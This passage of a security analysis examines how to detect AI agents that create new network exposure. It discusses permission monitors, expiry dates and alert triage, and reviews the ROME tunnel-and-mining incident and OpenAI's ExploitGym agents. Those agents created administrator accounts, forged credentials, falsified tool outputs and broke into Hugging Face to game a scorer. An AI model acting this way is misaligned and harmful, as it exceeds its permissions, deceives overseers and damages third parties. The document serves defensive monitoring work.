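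Narrow permissions also stop legitimate work. In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested Portico, a monitor that starts a coding agent with only the files and tools its task needs. It can grant more access for part of the task, then revoke it. On tasks that often required extra files, an open-weight coding model completed 21% with its starting permissions alone, 87% with Portico's temporary grants and 97% with full access. The agent stayed within the task's limits in every run with Portico and in 92% of runs with full access.

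Santos-Grueiro also compared Portico with a version that granted the same access but never took it back. Both completed all ten test runs, so removing the access did not reduce task completion on those tasks. When the agent later tried to reuse the temporary access, Portico refused every time and the other version allowed it every time, a difference that follows almost directly from the design. Portico depends on someone writing down each task's limits in advance, which few people do for a request as casual as sharing a dashboard.

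### Expiry dates

An expiry date helps most when the danger builds up slowly. If an outsider has a chance $h$ of misusing an opening on any given day, the chance of misuse within $d$ days is

$$P(d) = 1 - (1-h)^d$$

Suppose a token has a 1% chance per day of leaking and being misused. If it stays valid until someone notices it 90 days later, the total chance is about 60%. If it expires after three days, the chance is 3%. A badly protected port might have a 50% chance per day of being exploited, which adds up to 88% over three days. An expiry date is therefore the main safeguard for the token, but for the port it is more important to limit who can reach it.

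Cloud providers already let administrators limit how long a port stays open and which addresses can reach it. Microsoft's *Examine just-in-time VM access requirements and VM eligibility* describes replacing permanently open management ports with rules that grant access on demand. For each port, an administrator sets the protocol, the allowed addresses and the maximum time. An agent could request access through such a system instead of editing the firewall itself. The provider would then close the port on time even if the agent had crashed.

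### A register of what the agent opened

A register is a list of everything the agent has opened, with enough detail to close it again. The detector's events supply most of the entries. For a more careful version of the dashboard session, the register might look like this:

| Opening | Who can use it | When it ends | How to close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard port | The colleague's address | Friday evening | Restore the old firewall rule and drop open connections |
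| SSH key, if the agent needs one at all | The agent | When the session ends | Delete that key from the accepted list |
| Access token | The colleague, for viewing only | Friday evening | Revoke the token |

The entries can't all expire when the session ends. The developer wanted a colleague to see the dashboard, and the colleague may not look until Thursday. If the software closed everything when the agent finished, it would undo the agent's work. Only the agent needs the SSH key, so the software should remove it as soon as the agent stops.

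Software outside the agent should do the removal, or at least check it. Portico ends a grant only after a trusted event, such as tests that Portico itself ran, and not when the agent claims the work is finished. It also records every grant and removal with a reason, so an investigator already has much of the register.

Exact names matter when an agent cleans up. Auto mode lets Claude delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session, but blocks it from deleting other people's databases and similar resources unless the user names them. A register lets an agent delete one particular key instead of guessing and possibly removing one that a colleague depends on.

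A system can hold some changes in a reversible state before they take effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area. The agent can restore an earlier snapshot, or the user can reject the changes before they become permanent. Since accepted SSH keys and many scheduled jobs are stored in files, a similar system could hold changes to them for review. It couldn't do much about the firewall, which belongs to the cloud provider. Closing a port also doesn't recover data that a stranger copied while it was open.

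### Informational flags in training

The November 2026 *Avalon-M1* report, based on training groups of agents in 147 simulated work environments, advises others to "keep runtime flags informational, and make blocks re-evaluable". An informational flag records a suspicion without stopping the agent. A re-evaluable block lifts if a later check no longer finds the problem.

The report lists 23 environments that needed fixes for false positives or hidden results, including cases where safeguards rejected programs that agents had built legitimately. One tampering check compares the agent's tools and test files with a baseline. It measures any difference again before blocking, and repeats the whole comparison on every call instead of storing an earlier result.

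False alarms are especially harmful in training because the model learns from them. If a safeguard wrongly stops an agent and the environment returns a score of zero, training treats the zero as a real result and discourages whatever the agent did. A rule that penalized opening any port could teach a model to avoid ordinary server work. A delayed response matters less in training, because outsiders can't reach a closed sandbox and its operators can discard it afterwards. The *Avalon-M1* team audited its records every one to three days, which is soon enough to correct a training environment but far too slow for a public port on a company's machine.

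In deployment, a new exposure rule could start out informational, flagging actions without blocking them, like a network policy in audit mode. After the trial period, the rule should stay informational only for openings that put little at risk. Blocks that can be re-evaluated suit deployment as well as training, since the user may approve the action a minute later or the agent may narrow it to one address.

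Some *Avalon-M1* training tasks needed internet access. Agents in 25 environments also probed the platform they were running on, though the team found no case in which an agent obtained credentials. An action flagged for opening a connection between a training sandbox and a real network should be blocked, as it would be on a company's own machines.

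## What two agent incidents show about the signal

In two incidents, AI agents opened up systems that nobody had asked them to open. The first involved an agent that an Alibaba-linked team was training in 2025, and the second involved a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing in 2026. The records of both incidents show what the agents opened, what raised the alarm and how long people took to recognise the cause. They also give some idea of whether a flag on new exposure would have fired sooner.

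### ROME's tunnel

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an agent model for coding and similar tasks. ROME learned partly by trial and error in a sandbox. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some alerts were for attempts to reach internal systems, and others for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

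The team first suspected an ordinary cause, such as a badly configured network rule or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with the training logs, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and that the agent had started these actions itself.

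In one case, the agent opened a remote-access tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address and used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of its tasks or necessary to complete them.

The Axios headline *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* suggests a motive, but *Let It Flow* only describes the behaviour as a side effect of training. Flagging new exposure wouldn't require settling whether the agent had a motive.

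The signal might have fired before the firewall did, but only for the tunnel, because probing a network and mining cryptocurrency don't add network exposure, persistence or credentials. *Let It Flow* doesn't say whether the firewall also flagged the tunnel, or whether the tunnel came before the first alert.

The more certain benefit is that a detector monitoring tool calls could have identified the episode and the command, whereas the firewall could identify only the server. The team would not have had to match timestamps, though the paper doesn't give the dates needed to calculate the time saved.

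The flag would also have needed a narrow scope, because ROME's training material included system administration, and an agent doing that work may often start services and create accounts in its container. A tunnel from the container to an unknown outside address is presumably much rarer.

### OpenAI's agents and the package server

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes that were supposed to have no internet access, but they could fetch software from an internal package server. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved. Agents looked for the answers elsewhere, and some of them broke into Hugging Face because they thought it might hold the solutions.

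Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research carried out METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. In their reasoning, those that joined most often said they wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it.

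The agents added all three kinds of exposure to OpenAI's own systems. The times below are in UTC:

| What the agents added | When | When OpenAI acted |
|---|---|---|
| Two administrator accounts on the package server | June 26, 20:28 and 20:37 | July 5, after an outage |
| A plug-in that could run commands on the server | Downloaded June 26, first ran June 29 | July 5, after the same outage |
| Access tokens valid for a year | July 9 | July 20, when it cut research agents off from the server |
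| A forged administrator credential | July 13 | July 20, by the same measure |
| Public load balancers, which can pass internet traffic to internal machines | July 19 | July 20, when it blocked the creation of new ones |
| Another administrator account | July 19, 16:48 | July 20, 00:55, when it deleted the account |

In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

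An event on July 19 strongly supports the premise that exposure is dangerous whoever created it. In a separate test, agents running on a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. They could use it regardless of why the earlier agents had left it there.

### Three weekend alerts

OpenAI's existing monitoring raised three relevant alerts, all on a Saturday or Sunday. OpenAI doesn't say whether weekend staffing affected the response.

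The first came on June 27, within about a day of the first two administrator accounts. A security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many ports to see which ones respond. Responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network. But the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. In a test of hacking ability, a port sweep probably looked much like harmless activity.

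An internal OpenAI team had noticed warning signs even earlier, around May 26, when it saw an agent using the message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. In early July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the board or understand its significance.

The second alert came on July 5, after the agents' activity overloaded the package server and made it unavailable. Responders now found an unauthorised account and the plug-ins, concluded that someone had gained administrator control, and took the server offline the same day. By then, the first account had existed for almost nine days. OpenAI rebuilt the server with tighter restrictions and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, agents reached the internet again. The responders had recognised and removed the new exposure but hadn't dealt with the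 behaviour that produced it.

The third alert, at 12:03 on July 19, flagged unusual use of identities connected with the package server. OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, gained full control of an underlying machine and created another administrator account.

Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts, responders would have stopped the agents by about 12:33 unless they could show that the alert was false. The agents read the secrets about two hours later, at 14:43. But to stop them by 12:33, someone would have had to see the alert immediately and be able to shut everything down, and OpenAI was still building tools for rapid shutdown when it published its report.

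OpenAI learned on July 20 that it was linked to the Hugging Face attack, 23 days after the first alert. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI discovered the link when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the attack. A few days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI dates that first contact to July 17, while Willison's timeline has July 16.

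### Automated triage at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack from the target's side. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, which reproduces parts of that report, reports about 17,600 recovered actions between July 9 and July 13. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first ran a command on Hugging Face's machines at 16:07 on July 11. The last recorded action came 46 hours later, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off network access.

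During those hours, the agents created new openings by starting highly privileged containers, connecting a compromised machine to the company's private network and leaving a program running that repeatedly fetched new commands. But they also relied heavily on existing access. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes a stolen credential that gave administrator access to several clusters because of an old configuration error. A flag for new exposure wouldn't have caught the use of that credential.

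Automated triage detected the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts the company's security signals, and the correlation between signals revealed the compromise. Hugging Face was already responding before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved.

The difficulty was getting people to respond. According to noze, several security systems produced signals, but the alerts didn't get high enough priority. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* similarly concludes that the correlation engine worked but failed to get operators' attention, and that staff ignored blocked attacks for several days. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't give the time of the decisive alert, so it's unclear how long a person took to act. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes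 on any day of the week.

The volume of activity made this harder, because most of the agents' actions failed and the successful ones were scattered among them. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the attack for security chiefs, notes on the website of SANS, a security training organisation, that the early probes individually fell below the threshold for escalation. An exposure flag has an advantage in an attack this noisy because a new privileged container or administrator account can be worth reviewing on its own.

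It is less clear how often such a flag would have fired. Kaspersky says that a single key registered 181 devices on the private network without causing an alert. noze says that the agent used a key to reach 181 devices that were already registered. A rule about new devices could have fired 181 times if Kaspersky is right, but perhaps only once or twice if noze is.

Hugging Face also investigated the attack with language models, and the investigation took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to analyse the attack data because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself. An operator who wants a model to review exposure flags should therefore test it on real attack logs first.

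### How early an exposure flag could have fired

A rule that flagged every new administrator account on OpenAI's package server would have fired at 20:28 on June 26, almost nine days before responders found an unauthorised account there and nearly 15 days before agents first ran a command at Hugging Face. But it would have fired only about a day before the port-sweep alert, which didn't stop the test.

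A flag on the new administrator account might have been more persuasive than one on the port sweep, because a hacking test would explain a port sweep but not a new administrator on a shared server. When responders found such an account on July 5, they took the server offline the same day. This is some evidence that the account was persuasive, but the server had already failed by then, so they had more reason to investigate and less to lose by shutting it down.

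The detector would also have had to compare the package server's own list of accounts before and after the agent acted. From inside the agent's sandbox, creating the account was a series of web requests to a server that the agent had permission to use, so a detector that checked only the sandbox for open ports and new files could have missed the change. It also couldn't have relied on the agents' transcripts, because Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of those studied contained tool outputs that agents had falsified.

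The scope of the rule matters as much here as it did for ROME. ExploitGym asks agents to break into a target machine, so if the rule had flagged every opening on those targets, most flags would have been for agents doing the assigned task. Flagging administrator accounts on shared servers would have required far less review time. At ten minutes each, reviewing the 22 accounts that responders removed on July 20 would have taken less than four hours. OpenAI doesn't report how many administrator accounts its staff legitimately created in the same period, so the total review time is unknown.

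An even broader flag might have fired on May 26, when agents in a different workload set up a public web relay on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI has found no evidence linking the relay to the July attack, but the flag would still have been an early sign that agents would put services on the public internet without permission.

The flag would have missed some important steps. The message board began on May 12 with a credential OpenAI had deliberately given the agents, so it involved no new port, account or token. A forged credential may also be missing from the server's records, because the server never issued it. The July 19 alert was based on how identities were being used, and probably covered this gap better than a list of new credentials would have.

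Lee recommends decoys such as fake credentials and fake package servers, which no legitimate user has reason to touch. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires. Like an exposure flag, a decoy works without judging intent, but harmless actions should trigger it far less often. It can't detect new exposure directly, so it would supplement the flag, not replace it.

### Would OpenAI's production safeguards have worked?

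OpenAI claims that the safeguards on its commercial products, which weren't running in the test, "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". It supports this claim with evidence about several systems, and some of that evidence is much more relevant than the rest.

The weakest evidence concerns the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. OpenAI says they would have flagged high-risk outputs from ExploitGym, which is easy to believe because the test involves exploiting security flaws. But a filter that flags the assigned task can't show that an agent has gone beyond it. OpenAI had turned these filters off to measure what the models could do, and leaving them on might have prevented the test.

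Auto-review, the model that checks risky actions in Codex, is closer to the proposed flag. In what OpenAI calls preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run from the incident. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it tested, what share "most" is, or how many harmless actions Auto-review would have flagged. A flag also has to trigger a response. In a product, Auto-review can ask the user, but these tests ran without a user, so OpenAI would have had to block the action or send it to someone else.

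OpenAI also tested the instructions and software that surround its models in Codex. With these in place, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. This suggests that the incident might not have happened under production conditions, but it doesn't show how quickly a monitor would have detected it.

OpenAI's most specific claim is that the current version of the monitor that reads models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The first confirmed leak from Hugging Face came at 04:38 on July 11, so the page would have arrived by early July 10. That would have left enough time to stop the agents if responders had acted on the page.

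The claim is plausible because the agents often reasoned explicitly about cheating. But it describes the monitoring that OpenAI expanded after the incident. OpenAI also got better at finding this kind of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight" when it later reviewed old runs. A monitor should do well on an attack that its developers studied before improving it, and OpenAI doesn't say how often this one would have paged people about harmless runs.

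METR's investigators didn't check the claim. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards, and they didn't see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings, but it doesn't say whether this claim was one of them.

People saw the June 27 alert and let the test continue, and they could have done the same after an earlier alert. The new rule about pausing severe cases is therefore probably as important as the better monitor. Coverage is probably as important too, because OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring of reasoning on internal coding and paid less attention to research tests like this one. An exposure flag limited to the same coding agents would also have missed the incident.

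### The missing false alarms

These incidents don't help us choose between the strong and weak versions of the proposal. Nobody had authorised ROME's tunnel or the administrator accounts, so a sound check on authorisation would have left both flags in place.

The cases are also known only because someone noticed them. ROME's activity set off a firewall, and OpenAI's agents crashed a server and broke into a company with its own security team. An agent that quietly left one spare key on a machine might never appear in an incident report. Sabin (2026) notes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that only in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack did Anthropic and Meta report that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. The number of known cases therefore depends partly on how hard companies look.

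Neither case provides a false positive rate. A rule about administrator accounts is easy to choose after learning that agents created 22 of them, and Elastic had the same benefit of hindsight when it matched its detection rules to the attack. To estimate the rate, OpenAI could run the rule on several months of ordinary records from its shared servers and count how many new accounts had a legitimate reason. The same records might reveal openings that nobody noticed at the time.
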